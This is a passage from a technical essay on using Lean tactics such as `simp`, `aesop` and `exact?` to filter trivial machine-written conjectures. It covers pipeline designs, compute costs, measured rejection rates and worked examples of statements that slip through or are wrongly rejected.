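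Another candidate, rightmost(mirror(x)) = leftmost(x), follows from the second lemma if we put mirror(x) in place of x and then use the first. With Metis in the routine tactic, Hipster proved the candidate without induction and discarded it. With only the simplifier, Hipster kept it, because the simplifier replaces left sides of known equations with right sides, and neither lemma's left side occurs in the candidate.

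The lemmas Hipster has already proved also affect which conjectures it discards. In *Automated Theory Exploration for Interactive Theorem Proving*, Johansson applied a later version of Hipster to two functions that reverse a list. QuickSpec proposed 17 equations, and Hipster kept two. It discarded the equation stating that the two functions agree, which was the exercise Johansson had set out to prove. Hipster had failed to prove this equation at first, but after it proved a more general lemma, the easy tactic could prove the equation as a special case, so Hipster discarded it as trivial. With a weaker easy tactic, Hipster kept two more equations, including this one with its sides swapped.

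Unlike the conjectures that survive filtering in a language-model loop, few of Hipster's are false, because QuickSpec tests each equation on hundreds of random inputs. In *Exploring Mathematical Conjecturing with Large Language Models*, Johansson and Smallbone (2023) used GPT-4 to generate conjectures instead. Most of the general-purpose laws, such as associativity, that it suggested for a small library of drawing functions were false. QuickSpec also avoids some trivial conjectures before any tactic runs. For example, once it has found x·0 = 0, it builds no further expressions containing x·0 (Johansson and Smallbone, 2021, *Automated Conjecturing in QuickSpec*). A language model doesn't enumerate statements systematically, so trivial ones have to be filtered out after it generates them.

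### Six tactics in a fixed order

Porto built a test of this kind for Lean as part of AViD Journal, a program that judges whether the theorems in a mathematics article are new. The test tries `decide`, `norm_num`, `simp`, `omega` and `tauto` for up to ten seconds each, then `aesop` for up to 30 seconds, and stops at the first success. It could also be used in a training loop.

The order of the tactics affects the running time but not the result, since one success is enough to filter out a statement. Suppose two tactics take c₁ and c₂ seconds and close fractions p₁ and p₂ of the statements. Running the first one first takes c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ seconds on average, and this order is faster if p₁/c₁ is greater than p₂/c₂. For example, suppose a quick tactic takes one second and closes 10% of statements, and a slow one takes 20 seconds and closes 30%. Starting with the quick one takes 1 + 0.9 × 20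 = 19 seconds on average, and starting with the slow one takes 20 + 0.7 × 1 = 20.7. For a statement that passes the filter, the order makes no difference because every tactic runs.

Stopping at the first tactic that succeeds makes the results harder to interpret. Porto tried the test on 24 theorems, and it proved six: three with `norm_num`, two with `aesop` and one with `decide`. The other tactics recorded no successes, but `simp`, `omega` and `tauto` came after `norm_num` in the sequence. One of the three theorems that `norm_num` proved was n ≤ n + 1, which `omega` can also prove. A designer would have to run every tactic on every statement to find out which ones are redundant.

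The verdict matched Porto's expectation in all 22 cases where there was one. Only four of these were meant to be trivial, and Porto chose the theorems, so the check provides little evidence about error rates on machine-written conjectures.

### Why `exact?` counts as a test of prior existence

`exact?` can also close statements automatically, but Porto leaves it off the list of six tactics because it looks for a theorem someone has already proved, while the six try to prove the statement by general methods. AViD Journal uses `exact?` in a separate test of whether a theorem already exists. A search engine first looks for the theorem in Mathlib, and if it finds nothing, `exact?` runs for up to 15 seconds.

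`exact?` proves the infinitude of the primes in one step, but none of the six tactics closed it in Porto's check. A filter that treated a proof by `exact?` the same as a proof by one of those tactics would label the theorem trivial.

*Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda and colleagues, 2025) uses `exact?` in the same way. The system sends a new conjecture to its prover only if the conjecture is well-formed and `exact?` can't derive it from Mathlib, the theorems already proved, or the conjectures already accepted. Whether a conjecture passes therefore depends on the order in which conjectures arrive, as it did in Hipster. Kasaura and colleagues also used `exact?` to check whether the system had discovered a particular theorem about topology, by placing that theorem after the generated library and running the tactic on it.

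Other designers don't make this separation. The filter in *ProofOptimizer*, which includes `exact?` among its 16 tactics, was meant to remove theorems that were too easy to be useful. For that purpose, it may not matter whether a theorem was known or merely simple, but a designer can't tell which from the verdict alone.

### Preparing the goal and chaining tactics

Some tactics fail on an easy statement because of the form in which it arrives. In `example : τ := by t`, the variables and hypotheses are all part of τ, so the goal often begins with "for all" or "if". Take this statement:

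```lean
example : ∀ x : ℝ, 2 < x → 1 < x := by
  intros
  linarith
```

`linarith` needs either a goal that is a comparison or hypotheses that yield a contradiction, and at the start it has neither. `intros` introduces x as a variable and 2 < x as a hypothesis, leaving the goal 1 < x, which `linarith` can prove.

The same `intros` step can make `decide` fail. If x ranges over a type with five elements, `decide` can prove a "for all" statement by checking all five. After `intros`, x is a free variable and `decide` has nothing to compute. A designer should therefore keep the plain tactics on the list and add versions that start with `intros`, since adding tactics can only increase the number of conjectures rejected.

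Definitions cause a similar problem. Kasaura and colleagues' conjectures use properties called P1, P2 and P3, which are new to Mathlib. A set A has property P2 if it is contained in interior(closure(interior(A))). The whole space obviously has this property, because its interior and closure are again the whole space. `simp [P2]` should prove this, but plain `simp` should fail because it doesn't unfold P2. A filter for statements with new definitions needs to pass their names to its tactics. (The outcomes in these examples follow from how the tactics work, not from test runs.)

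Tactics can also work in sequence. *ProofOptimizer* combines its 16 tactics in one macro called `AUTO`, which runs them one after another, ignores failures and repeats on whatever goals remain. If a tactic simplifies the goal without closing it, the next one starts from the simpler goal. For example, `simp` might turn a statement into a linear inequality that `linarith` can prove, even if neither could prove the original alone. `AUTO` removed 41% of 518,000 theorems taken from the individual steps of proof outlines. That figure doesn't separate the effect of chaining from that of having 16 tactics.

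Adding a step to a chain of tactics can make the filter lose proofs it would otherwise find. The definition above counts a chain as a single tactic, so the new step changes that tactic instead of lengthening the list. For example, an extra normalization step could rearrange an expression into a form that a later tactic can't use. To avoid losing proofs this way, a designer can run the tactics separately first and the chain last.

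### Before or after the prover, and rejecting or flagging

Most of these filters run before the prover, to save proving time. Onda and colleagues check that a conjecture is well-formed, then run `exact?`, then `aesop`, and only later attempt proofs. *ProofOptimizer* gave the theorems that `AUTO` didn't prove to a prover with 32 billion parameters, which made four attempts at each. Filtering out 211,000 theorems saved about 844,000 attempts.

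A designer can instead filter after the prover has run, discarding statements whose proofs are short. *MPS-Prover* (2025) drops theorems with proofs of at most three steps, a limit chosen by trying values from two to five. This removed about 40% of its initial training data. The short proofs relied mostly on a few elementary tactics, such as `simp_all` and `nlinarith`. *Aristotle* (2025) also applies measures of nontriviality to proofs that its search has found.

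Filtering after the prover has run requires no extra tactic runs, and false statements never reach the filter. But it saves none of the prover's time, and its result depends on the proof the prover happens to write, which can be long even when the statement is easy. When *ProofOptimizer* shortened a prover's solutions to miniF2F problems, a significant number shrank to one step, typically a call to a tactic such as `linarith`. A rule based on the length of the original proof would have kept many of these problems.

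*Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also runs automation first, but to find proofs rather than to filter conjectures. Its system tries `native_decide`, `simp`, `aesop`, `ring` and `norm_num` on a competition problem and calls a prover model only if all five fail. Removing the tactics reduced the number of problems solved from 18 to 11 on a set of 75 recent contest problems, but left it at 17 on a harder set.

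The drop suggests that the prover, with 32 parallel attempts per problem, missed several statements that a single tactic could prove. So a filter may sometimes reject a statement that the prover could still have learned from, although seven problems and one prover are too few to say how often. Sun and colleagues also run their procedure on the negation of each statement. A filter could do the same to catch some false conjectures, with up to twice the computation.

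A filter can either delete the conjectures that automation proves or label them. Hipster discards trivial equations, while AViD Journal and Onda and colleagues attach a label. A label is more useful if it records every tactic that succeeded and how long each one took. The designer can then work out what any weaker filter, with fewer tactics or smaller budgets, would have caught without running Lean again. However, the filter then has to try every tactic instead of stopping at the first success.

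### What the filter costs

Porto's budgets add up to 5 × 10 + 30 = 80 seconds per statement. For 10,000 statements, the most the filter can take is

10,000 × 80 s = 800,000 core-seconds ≈ 222 core-hours

if each tactic uses one core. On 128 cores this is about 1.7 hours. In a larger loop, the bill grows quickly. Dong and Ma's Lean run produced 3.6 million conjectures, for which the same filter could need 80,000 core-hours, or 26 days on 128 cores.

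These are upper limits. The filter stops early on statements it rejects, and a tactic often fails long before its time is up, as `omega` does on statements about real numbers. Shorter timeouts lower these limits but weaken the filter. They also widen the gap between the filter's timeouts and the time allowed for the prover's own proofs, which is 120 seconds in Sun and colleagues' system.

The figures also apply only when Mathlib is already in memory. Xin and colleagues checked 5,000 proofs on a machine with eight virtual cores. Two servers that kept Mathlib loaded each handled about 2.1 proofs per second, while starting a new Lean process for each proof was about half as fast. A filter that starts a new process for every tactic would load Mathlib up to six times per statement, and Porto found that loading then takes up most of the running time. If the time limit includes loading, the tactics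 also get less time than intended, which weakens the filter even though its settings haven't changed.

One kind of server reuses its Lean processes and took 0.75 seconds per proof. The other took 1.05 seconds because it runs each request in its own sandboxed process, so that a crash or a runaway tactic can't affect the next request.

At 2.1 proofs per second on eight cores, checking a proof takes about 3.8 core-seconds. The filter's maximum of 80 seconds is therefore equivalent to checking about 21 proofs. That is more than the eight attempts per statement in Bailey and colleagues' loop and fewer than the 32 in Dong and Ma's. Since checking is only part of the cost of an attempt, the comparison must also include the time that the prover spends writing proofs. If the filter rejects a fraction r of the statements, costs F per statement and saves the cost P of all attempts at each rejected one,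 it pays for itself in compute when

r × P > F

With r = 10% and the full 80 seconds, the attempts at one statement would have to use the equivalent of more than 800 core-seconds.

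## How many statements do these filters remove?

How much a filter saves depends on r, the share of statements it rejects, which few papers report. Onda and colleagues give the most detailed count. Their pipeline ran `exact?` on about 11,000 machine-written conjectures and removed 62% of them, then ran `aesop` on the rest and removed 9% of those.

### From 12,289 conjectures to 3,776

OpenAI's o3 generated the conjectures, using 40 whole Mathlib files as seeds. It was prompted to write as many theorems as possible that were "similar but not identical" to those in the file. o3 wrote only the statements. A program added the imports and copied the variable declarations and namespaces from the seed file, which kept o3 from inventing libraries. After each round, the conjectures that were well-formed and passed the `exact?` filter became the seed file for the next. The process stopped after 15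 rounds, or earlier if a round produced nothing new. It reached the 15-round limit for 25 of the 40 files.

| Stage | Statements left | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Generated by o3 | 12,289 | |
| Well-formed | 10,950 | 1,339 (10.9%) |
| Not closed by `exact?` | 4,130 | 6,820 (62.3%) |
| Not closed by `aesop` | 3,776 | 354 (8.6%) |

The figure for `exact?` includes both restatements of Mathlib theorems and repeats of earlier conjectures, because the tactic searched both. Onda and colleagues give only the totals, so the split is unknown. Repeats should become more common as the collection grows, so a run of three rounds would probably have had a lower rejection rate than a run of 15. False conjectures may also have raised the figure. For example, if an early conjecture wrongly states that every set is open, `exact?` can use it to close any later statement that a particular set is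 open.

`aesop` doesn't depend on earlier conjectures in this way, because the pipeline strips annotations such as `@[simp]` from them, so they never become rules. The `aesop` test also didn't affect what o3 wrote next, since the conjectures that `aesop` proved stayed in the seed file.

### What the order of the tests hides

`aesop` ran only on the 4,130 conjectures that `exact?` had failed to close. To find what it would have caught alone, we would need to know how it does on the other 6,820. Let a be the share of those that `aesop` can close. Its rejection rate on all the well-formed conjectures would then be

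(354 + 6,820a) / 10,950

This is 3.2% if a = 0 and 65.5% if a = 1. It is higher than the reported 8.6% whenever a is higher than 8.6%.

Onda and colleagues did not measure a, but it is probably well above that level. Both `exact?` and `aesop` should prove a conjecture that restates a theorem tagged `[simp]`, such as x + 0 = x, but this pipeline attributes the proof to `exact?`. When Qian, Clune and colleagues (2025) tested tactics on Mathlib's own theorems in *Lean-auto*, they ran each test in the state of the library just before the theorem's declaration. Otherwise, `simp_all` could have proved a tagged theorem by citing it. Under those conditions, `aesop` proved 22.6% of the theorems. If a had that value here, `aesop` alone would have rejected about 17% of the conjectures, twice the reported figure.

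One seed file, Mathlib's file on commutators in groups, contained a single theorem. Without the phrase "as many as possible" in the prompt, o3 wrote one conjecture from it, which was not well-formed. With the phrase, o3 wrote 412, of which 392 were well-formed and 108 non-trivial. The tests thus removed 72% of the well-formed conjectures, compared with 66% over the 40 files. The count for this file doesn't separate conjectures removed by `exact?` from those removed by `aesop`, so 72% is not a rate for `aesop` alone.

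### Rates from other pipelines

In *MathlibLemma*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how many statements `aesop` proves without running `exact?` first. Their system looks for "folklore lemmas", facts that mathematicians use without comment but that Mathlib lacks. GPT-5.1 read 109 Mathlib files and proposed 9,148 lemmas. The same model then judged whether each was mathematically correct, which removed 33%, and tried to repair those that Lean could not interpret. This left 4,317 well-formed statements, of which `aesop` proved 289, or 6.7%.

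That is lower than the 8.6% from o3's conjectures, even though no earlier test had removed the easiest statements. The difference may come from the prompts, since one asked for variations on existing theorems and the other for missing facts. But the models and Mathlib files also differed, and neither team states a budget for `aesop` with its result, so the cause is unclear.

The rate also varied by subject. `aesop` closed 4.1% of the statements in what Liu and colleagues call foundational areas, such as real analysis and matrices, 6.6% in applied areas such as martingales and convex analysis, and 10.8% in abstract areas such as category theory. Of the statements that remained, seven language models together proved 47% of the foundational ones but only 31% of the abstract ones. The gap was wider for Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained for Lean, which proved 27% and 8%. A high rejection rate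 in an area may therefore mean only that Mathlib has good `aesop` rules and `simp` lemmas there, not that the area is easy for a prover.

| Pipeline | Source of the statements | Tactics | Budget | Statements tested | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onda and colleagues | o3 | `exact?` | not stated with the result | 10,950 | 62.3% |
| Onda and colleagues | o3 | `aesop`, after `exact?` | not stated with the result | 4,130 | 8.6% |
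| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | `aesop` | not stated with the result | 4,317 | 6.7% |
| Porto | mostly theorems picked by hand | `decide`, `norm_num`, `simp`, `omega`, `tauto`, `aesop` | 10 s each, 30 s for `aesop` | 24 | 25% |

Porto's 25% comes from hand-picked test cases. The set does include one theorem that a language model wrote when asked for an original result about even numbers, and `aesop` proved it.

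At the other extreme, neither `exact?` nor `aesop` closed any of the 20 candidates in *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (Wong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). The system is designed to find conjectures that could reorganize a field, and it scores candidates for novelty and significance before the Lean tests. The sample is too small to show that the `aesop` rate differs from 8.6%, because at that rate 20 statements would include no closed ones about one time in six. For `exact?`, the difference from 62% is far too large to be chance, and it fits the aim of moving away from the library. Wong and colleagues treat failure by `aesop` as evidence that a statement has nontrivial structure, but `aesop` also fails on false statements.

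These seem to be the only available rejection rates for named tactics on machine-written conjectures, and only two of the pipelines tested more than a few dozen statements. Other systems don't produce a comparable number for `aesop`. Kasaura and colleagues don't run such a test, and Dong and Ma, like Bailey and colleagues, rely on the prover's solve rate.

The table gives no separate rate for `simp`, `omega`, `decide` or `norm_num` on a large set of conjectures. A filter that tried more tactics would probably remove more statements than `aesop` did in either large measurement, because `aesop` has no procedure for linear arithmetic. The 41% in *ProofOptimizer* is much higher, but it comes from single steps of proof outlines, which should be easier to prove than free-standing conjectures.

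By the break-even condition from the previous section, r × P > F, running `aesop` as a filter saves compute only if all the proof attempts at a statement would take more than about 12 to 15 times as much compute as the `aesop` run, for r between 8.6% and 6.7%. At the 62% that Onda and colleagues found for `exact?`, the attempts need to take only about 1.6 times as much compute as the search. In a pipeline like theirs, most of the saving comes from removing known and repeated statements, and removing those that general automation can prove adds much less.

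### How much of Mathlib the same tactics prove

Human-written theorems offer a much larger sample. Qian and colleagues started from 176,904 Mathlib theorems and left out 27,762 whose statement or proof mentions something declared by the same command. They gave each tactic 10 seconds per theorem. For tactics running inside Lean, they also enforced this limit as 65,536 heartbeats. The percentages below are shares of the 149,135 theorems in their results.

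| Tool | Without premises | With premises |
|---|---|---|
| `rfl` | 19,896 (13.3%) | takes none |
| `simp_all` | 9,833 (6.6%) | 28,096 (18.8%) |
| `aesop` | 33,762 (22.6%) | 47,060 (31.6%) |
| Lean-auto with Duper | no result given | 54,570 (36.6%) |

The premises are the theorems that the human proof used. Supplying them imitates a perfect search for relevant lemmas, which suits a test of Lean-auto, since its job is to translate a problem once someone has chosen the lemmas. (`rfl` proves equations whose two sides Lean can reduce to the same expression.)

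Lean-auto solved 41.5% of the theorems when Qian and colleagues pooled the results from Duper and three external provers. Lean-auto accepts the external provers' answers without rebuilding their proofs, so a filter that requires a proof checked by Lean could count only Duper's results. All the tools together solved 53.2%.

*Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) reports a similar test on 196,083 theorems from a newer Mathlib, with the same 10-second limit and premises again taken from the human proofs. Its hammer, which uses the prover Vampire, proved 49% of them. Five other tools, including `aesop`, `simp_all` and `grind`, together proved 53%, and adding the hammer raised this to 64%. Every proof in this comparison passed Lean's kernel, so a very strong filter could in principle reject more than half of a human-written library.

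However, a filter for new conjectures has no human proof to take premises from. The hammer in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (2025) chooses premises with a trained model, and it proved 33.3% of its Mathlib test theorems with the largest version of that model. Without premises, it did much worse on most parts of a second, non-Mathlib benchmark. The left-hand column of the table is therefore the relevant one for simple filters.

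In Qian and colleagues' results, `aesop` without premises took an average of 61 milliseconds on the theorems it proved. At most about 6% of those proofs can have taken a second or more, since a larger share would have pushed the average above 61 milliseconds. With a one-second limit, `aesop` would therefore have proved at least 21% of the theorems, compared with 22.6% in ten seconds. If conjectures behave similarly, `aesop` would spend most of a long time limit on statements it will never prove.

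### Why 22.6% and 8.6% are not comparable

`aesop` proves 22.6% of Mathlib's theorems without premises but closed only 8.6% of the o3 conjectures it tried. The two populations differ in too many ways for this gap to show that o3's conjectures are harder.

Earlier filtering accounts for part of the gap. The conjectures had already been filtered with `exact?`, but the Mathlib theorems had not been through any similar filter. Bodingbauer and Kovács note that in their test an earlier theorem sometimes already provided an equivalent result. Mathlib also contains many theorems that are easy on purpose, as the 13.3% for `rfl` shows. Contributors include these so that later proofs can rewrite with them. `exact?` would probably prove a conjecture of this kind using the library theorem that everything equals itself, so the conjecture would never reach `aesop`.

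Every Mathlib theorem is true, but some of the conjectures are false, and no tactic can prove a false statement. False statements alone would explain the gap if about 62% of o3's 4,130 novel conjectures were false, because the 354 proved would then be 22.6% of the remaining 1,564, matching the rate for Mathlib theorems. The available evidence can't rule this out, since nobody has sorted even the unsolved topology conjectures mentioned earlier into hard and false ones.

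False statements do very little to explain why `aesop` proves only 6.7% of Liu and colleagues' statements. Expert formalizers proved 107 of 138 sampled statements that all the models had failed on, and most of the rest lacked a hypothesis. From this sample, Liu and colleagues estimate that about 86% of the statements `aesop` didn't prove are provable. Excluding the unprovable ones would raise `aesop`'s rate only to 7.7%.

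The state of the library, by contrast, should make the conjectures easier to close. Qian and colleagues hid each theorem and everything after it, whereas automation can try to prove the conjectures using all of Mathlib, including lemmas that people added later for related purposes. The Lean versions also differed (4.15 for the Mathlib test and a 4.18 release candidate for o3's conjectures), as did the sets of tagged lemmas. A fair comparison would run the same tactics, with the same budget and version of Mathlib, on both the theorems and the conjectures before any use of `exact?`, and would count only statements known to be true.

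## Which easy statements get through, and which good ones are rejected?

An automation filter makes two kinds of mistake. It passes some statements that have short, routine proofs, and it rejects some that have real mathematical content or that the prover could still learn from. Nobody has counted either kind on a large set of machine-written conjectures, so most of the evidence comes from individual statements. The richest source is Onda and colleagues' appendix of 26 generated theorems about open sets, with proofs. They don't report how `aesop` did on each one. The verdicts below are inferences from how the tactics work, except those that come from Porto's tests or from a published proof.

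### Facts hidden behind a definition

A set is semi-open if it lies inside the closure of its interior. The appendix defines this property and proves that the empty set has it (slightly shortened here):

```lean
def SemiOpen (A : Set X) : Prop := A ⊆ closure (interior A)

theorem semi_open_empty : SemiOpen (∅ : Set X) := by
  simp [SemiOpen, closure_empty]
```

The name `SemiOpen` in the brackets tells `simp` to unfold the definition. The goal becomes ∅ ⊆ closure(interior(∅)), which is immediate because the empty set is a subset of every set. Without that name, `simp` has nothing to work on, because an ordinary `def` isn't reducible. Adding the local definition to the call should therefore reverse the filter's verdict:

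```lean
example : SemiOpen (∅ : Set X) := by simp             -- should fail
example : SemiOpen (∅ : Set X) := by simp [SemiOpen]  -- should succeed
```

`aesop` should fail for a similar reason. According to a 2024 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive, Aesop looks up its rules in an index that unfolds only reducible definitions. Aesop therefore never tries a rule about subsets on a goal that begins with `SemiOpen`.

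Another theorem in the appendix assumes its own conclusion. A set B is pre-open if B ⊆ interior(closure(B)), and the theorem is that if closure(A) is pre-open, then closure(A) ⊆ interior(closure(A)). By definition, the hypothesis means closure(A) ⊆ interior(closure(closure(A))), which is the conclusion because closure(closure(A)) = closure(A).

In an extreme case, the definition itself is empty. While developing AViD Journal, Porto found that a model had formalized a theorem about congruent numbers (the areas of right triangles with rational sides) with the definition `CongruentNumber := True`. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists this as one of eleven suspicious patterns and notes that it hides the failure in a definition the theorem uses. The term `True.intro` proves that any number is "congruent" under this definition, but `simp` would not unfold it. This can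 happen only if the model may write definitions, and Onda and colleagues' conjecturer writes only statements.

In the Mathlib test by Qian and colleagues, `rfl` proved 10,063 more theorems than `simp_all` did without premises, so `simp_all` missed at least that many theorems that are true by unfolding definitions alone. `rfl` took an average of six milliseconds on the theorems it proved, so it would add little time to a filter, but it can't prove `semi_open_empty`, which isn't an equation.

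Some of the problems that *MathAdv* (2026) analyzes sound hard in prose but turn out to be easy once a prover expands the definitions, because it then only has to find an example that works and verify it. A tactic that expands the definitions but can't find the example will still fail.

### One named lemma away

Porto's test includes the statement that n is even if and only if 2 divides n. All six tactics failed on it, and Porto counts this as a correct verdict of non-trivial. Yet the proof is the name of one Mathlib lemma:

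```lean
example (n : ℕ) : Even n ↔ 2 ∣ n := even_iff_two_dvd
```

`simp` doesn't use the lemma by default, and Mathlib defines n as even when n = r + r for some r, so the two sides don't match as written. A filter that also ran `exact?` would find the lemma.

`exact?` has a limit of its own, which another theorem from the appendix illustrates:

```lean
theorem closure_interior_subset_closure (A : Set X) :
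    closure (interior A) ⊆ closure A := by
  apply closure_mono
  exact interior_subset
```

This proof uses two library lemmas, `closure_mono` (a larger set has a larger closure) and `interior_subset` (the interior of A lies inside A). `exact?` looks for one library theorem and tries to prove its conditions from the hypotheses. Here the condition needs a second library theorem, so `exact?` should fail unless Mathlib already contains the combined fact.

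`simp [closure_mono, interior_subset]` should succeed. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Rewrite Rules*, `simp` can turn a lemma that isn't an equation into a rule that rewrites the proposition to `True`, and it searches for proofs of any conditions. Plain `simp` lacks only the two lemma names.

Qian and colleagues found that `aesop` proved 14,651 Mathlib theorems, or 9.8% of those tested, only when it was given the lemmas from the human proof. Some of these proofs need several lemmas, so supplying a single lemma name would not be enough for all 14,651.

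### One induction or case split away

Porto also tested the statement that the first n odd numbers add up to n². None of the six tactics closed it. A proof by induction takes three lines:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) : ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

The last line splits off the final term of the sum, replaces the rest by k², and leaves k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)², which `ring` proves. None of the six tactics starts an induction on its own. Porto included the statement as a trap and considers "non-trivial" the right answer. Hipster's designers also counted statements that need induction as non-trivial. For a strong prover, though, such an induction is also routine.

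A missing case split has the same effect. No square leaves remainder 2 on division by 3, and the proof checks the three possible remainders of n:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) : n ^ 2 % 3 ≠ 2 := by
  have h : n % 3 = 0 ∨ n % 3 = 1 ∨ n % 3 = 2 := by omega
  rcases h with h | h | h <;> simp [Nat.pow_mod, h]
```

`omega` can't prove the statement alone because n² isn't linear, and `decide` can't because n ranges over infinitely many numbers. Once the proof splits on the remainder, each case is a small calculation. (Some statements pass because the calculation itself is too long for the budget, which is a separate problem.)

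### Padding

Seven of the 26 theorems in the appendix have unnecessary hypotheses. One is that if A is semi-open, then interior(A) ⊆ interior(closure(A)). The inclusion holds for every set A, because A lies inside its closure and taking interiors preserves inclusion.

A check for hypotheses that the proof never mentions misses some of these. Another of the seven assumes that A is alpha-open, meaning A ⊆ interior(closure(interior(A))), and concludes that interior(A) ⊆ interior(closure(interior(A))). The published proof uses the hypothesis, but the conclusion is true without it.

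One unneeded hypothesis adds very little work for a tactic, but many can make it reach its resource limit. `nlinarith` can form up to n(n + 1)/2 products from n inequalities, which is 10 for four inequalities and 210 for twenty. With `tauto`, each hypothesis of the form "p or q" can double the number of cases, so ten irrelevant ones can produce 1,024 cases.

The effect shows up even when the added facts are relevant. Qian and colleagues gave `aesop` the lemmas from each human proof as extra rules. It proved many more theorems with them, but failed on 1,353 (4%) of those it had proved without them. They don't analyze these failures, but the likely cause is that `aesop` had more to search in the same ten seconds.

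Padding can also go into the conclusion. This statement joins two easy facts that need different tactics:

```lean
example (m n : ℤ) (a b : ℝ) (h : m < n) :
    m + 1 ≤ n ∧ (a + b)^2 = a^2 + 2*a*b + b^2 := by
  constructor
  · omega
  · ring
```

`omega` can't expand the square and `ring` proves only equations, so neither can prove the whole statement. `aesop` can split the statement at the "and" but has no procedure for the algebra. `grind` should prove both parts. The hammer by Bodingbauer and Kovács checks for goals of the form "A and B" before it starts and reserves some of its time for proving A and B separately.

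### Renamed copies of hard theorems

If the tactics on the list fail on a library theorem, they also fail on a copy with renamed variables. The filter then accepts the copy as a hard new conjecture, although a prover that remembers the library can finish it with one name. This example copies half of Wilson's theorem, which characterizes prime numbers by a factorial:

```lean
example (m : ℕ) (h : ((m - 1).factorial : ZMod m) = -1) (hm : m ≠ 1) :
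    m.Prime := by
  exact Nat.prime_of_fac_equiv_neg_one h hm
```

Here `ZMod m` is the integers modulo m, and the statement says that m is prime if (m − 1)! leaves the same remainder as −1. `exact?` should catch this copy, but it is much less reliable when a conjecture changes more than the names. Four theorems in the appendix have these forms:

```lean
AlphaOpen A → interior A ⊆ interior (closure (interior A))
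AlphaOpen A → AlphaOpen (interior A)
SemiOpen A → AlphaOpen (interior A)
PreOpen A → PreOpen (interior A)
```

After unfolding and simplification, all four have the same conclusion, that interior(A) lies inside the interior of its closure. This is true for every set A because interior(A) is open, so none of the hypotheses is needed. `exact?` should still treat the four as different. To derive the third from the second, for example, it would have to show that a semi-open set is alpha-open, which is false in general.

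Liu and colleagues acknowledge that restatements of Mathlib facts may remain among their lemmas, because their checks rely mainly on syntax and light automation. They picked six of their proved lemmas, cleaned them up by hand and submitted them to Mathlib. Three were merged, two were not pursued, and reviewers rejected one as redundant with existing material, even though people had selected it carefully.

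A related problem arises when a model earns credit for dividing a proof into independent parts. In *ImProver 2*, Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026) count the intermediate goals in a proof and use heuristics to exclude trivial goals and duplicate wrappers. They say these heuristics reduce the problem but don't remove every questionable case.

### Substantial theorems that a tactic closes

Whether a rejection is wrong depends on the purpose of the filter. The irrationality of √2 is a classic theorem, and a program meant to identify new or interesting results shouldn't classify it as trivial. There is less reason to keep it in a training loop, because a prover that has learned to write `norm_num` will succeed on every attempt and learn nothing.

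`norm_num` proves this theorem with an extension that Mathlib documents. To show that the q-th root of a natural number n is irrational, the extension looks for a natural number k with

k^q < n < (k + 1)^q

If k^q < n < (k + 1)^q for some natural number k, then n is not a q-th power, so its q-th root is irrational. For √2, k = 1 works because 1 < 2 < 4. The extension finds k by binary search and also handles fractions and rational exponents. It doesn't need the argument about even and odd numbers used in the usual proof for √2.

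The extension is a general method, so Porto's exception for statements containing the word `Irrational` is rather broad. It keeps the irrationality of √2 from being rejected, but it also removes `norm_num`, which would have caught routine variants such as the irrationality of √7, where k = 2. A conjecturer could produce any number of these. The exception also applies when the word occurs only in a hypothesis, so an easy numerical claim about an irrational x might pass too. Skipping `norm_num` only when the conclusion is an irrationality claim would fix the second problem but not the first.

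A tag in the library can have the same effect as a special extension. The other half of Wilson's theorem is that (p − 1)! ≡ −1 modulo p for every prime p. Mathlib tags it `@[simp]`, so `simp` can close a copy of it in one step, while the converse above has no such tag. A filter that uses `simp` therefore rejects this half and keeps the converse.

Even the tagged half depends on how the conjecturer writes it:

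```lean
example (p : ℕ) [Fact p.Prime] :
    ((p - 1).factorial : ZMod p) = -1 := by simp  -- should succeed

example (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) :
    ((p - 1).factorial : ZMod p) = -1 := by simp  -- should fail
```

The tagged lemma requires primality in a wrapper called `Fact`, which Lean looks up automatically. The second version states primality as an ordinary hypothesis, and `simp` doesn't convert one into the other.

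Porto saw the same kind of reversal when `tauto` proved only one of the two formalizations of "a connected graph without cycles is a tree". Porto calls the success a false positive, but it is arguably a correct verdict on a poor formalization. If a tree is defined as a connected graph with no cycles, the theorem reduces to "p and q together imply p and q". It has real content under a different definition, such as a graph with exactly one path between any two vertices. In the theorem about four even numbers, by contrast, the more complicated formalization kept `aesop` from proving an easy fact. Porto concludes that triviality depends on the combination of formal statement, tactic and budget, not on the theorem alone.

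Stronger automation also closes statements that need an idea. Bodingbauer and Kovács give an example about a group in which every square commutes with every element. The claim is that every commutator aba⁻¹b⁻¹ also commutes with every element. The proof by hand depends on noticing that

aba⁻¹b⁻¹ = a² · (a⁻¹b)² · (b⁻¹)²

Each factor on the right is a square, so the product commutes with every element of the group. Their hammer proves the theorem in one call, using only the hypothesis and basic facts about groups. A prover that finds this factorization in two of eight attempts would learn from the theorem, but a filter that included the hammer would discard the theorem before the prover could train on it.

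Nobody has measured how often filters reject conjectures like this one. Mathlib gives a rough upper estimate, because people judged each of its theorems worth keeping, and `aesop` without premises proves 22.6% of them. Many of those are deliberately simple, so the share of Mathlib theorems that are substantial and would still be rejected must be lower.

### Repairs and what they cost

**Unfolding.** Instead of naming each local definition in the call to `simp`, a designer can use `simp!`, which unfolds all definitions (*Invoking the Simplifier*, The Lean Language Reference). For `aesop`, the designer can add an unfolding rule or change an option. Aesop's documentation gives the example `def T := ∀ x y : Nat, x = y`. By default, `aesop` can't introduce `x` and `y` when the goal is `T`, but it can if `introsTransparency?` is set to `.default`. In a 2023 exchange in the Zulip Chat Archive, a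 user's goal had this form, and `aesop` succeeded only after the user wrote `intro x` by hand. Jannis Limperg, who co-wrote Aesop, suspected a hidden definition and suggested both the unfolding rule and the option change.

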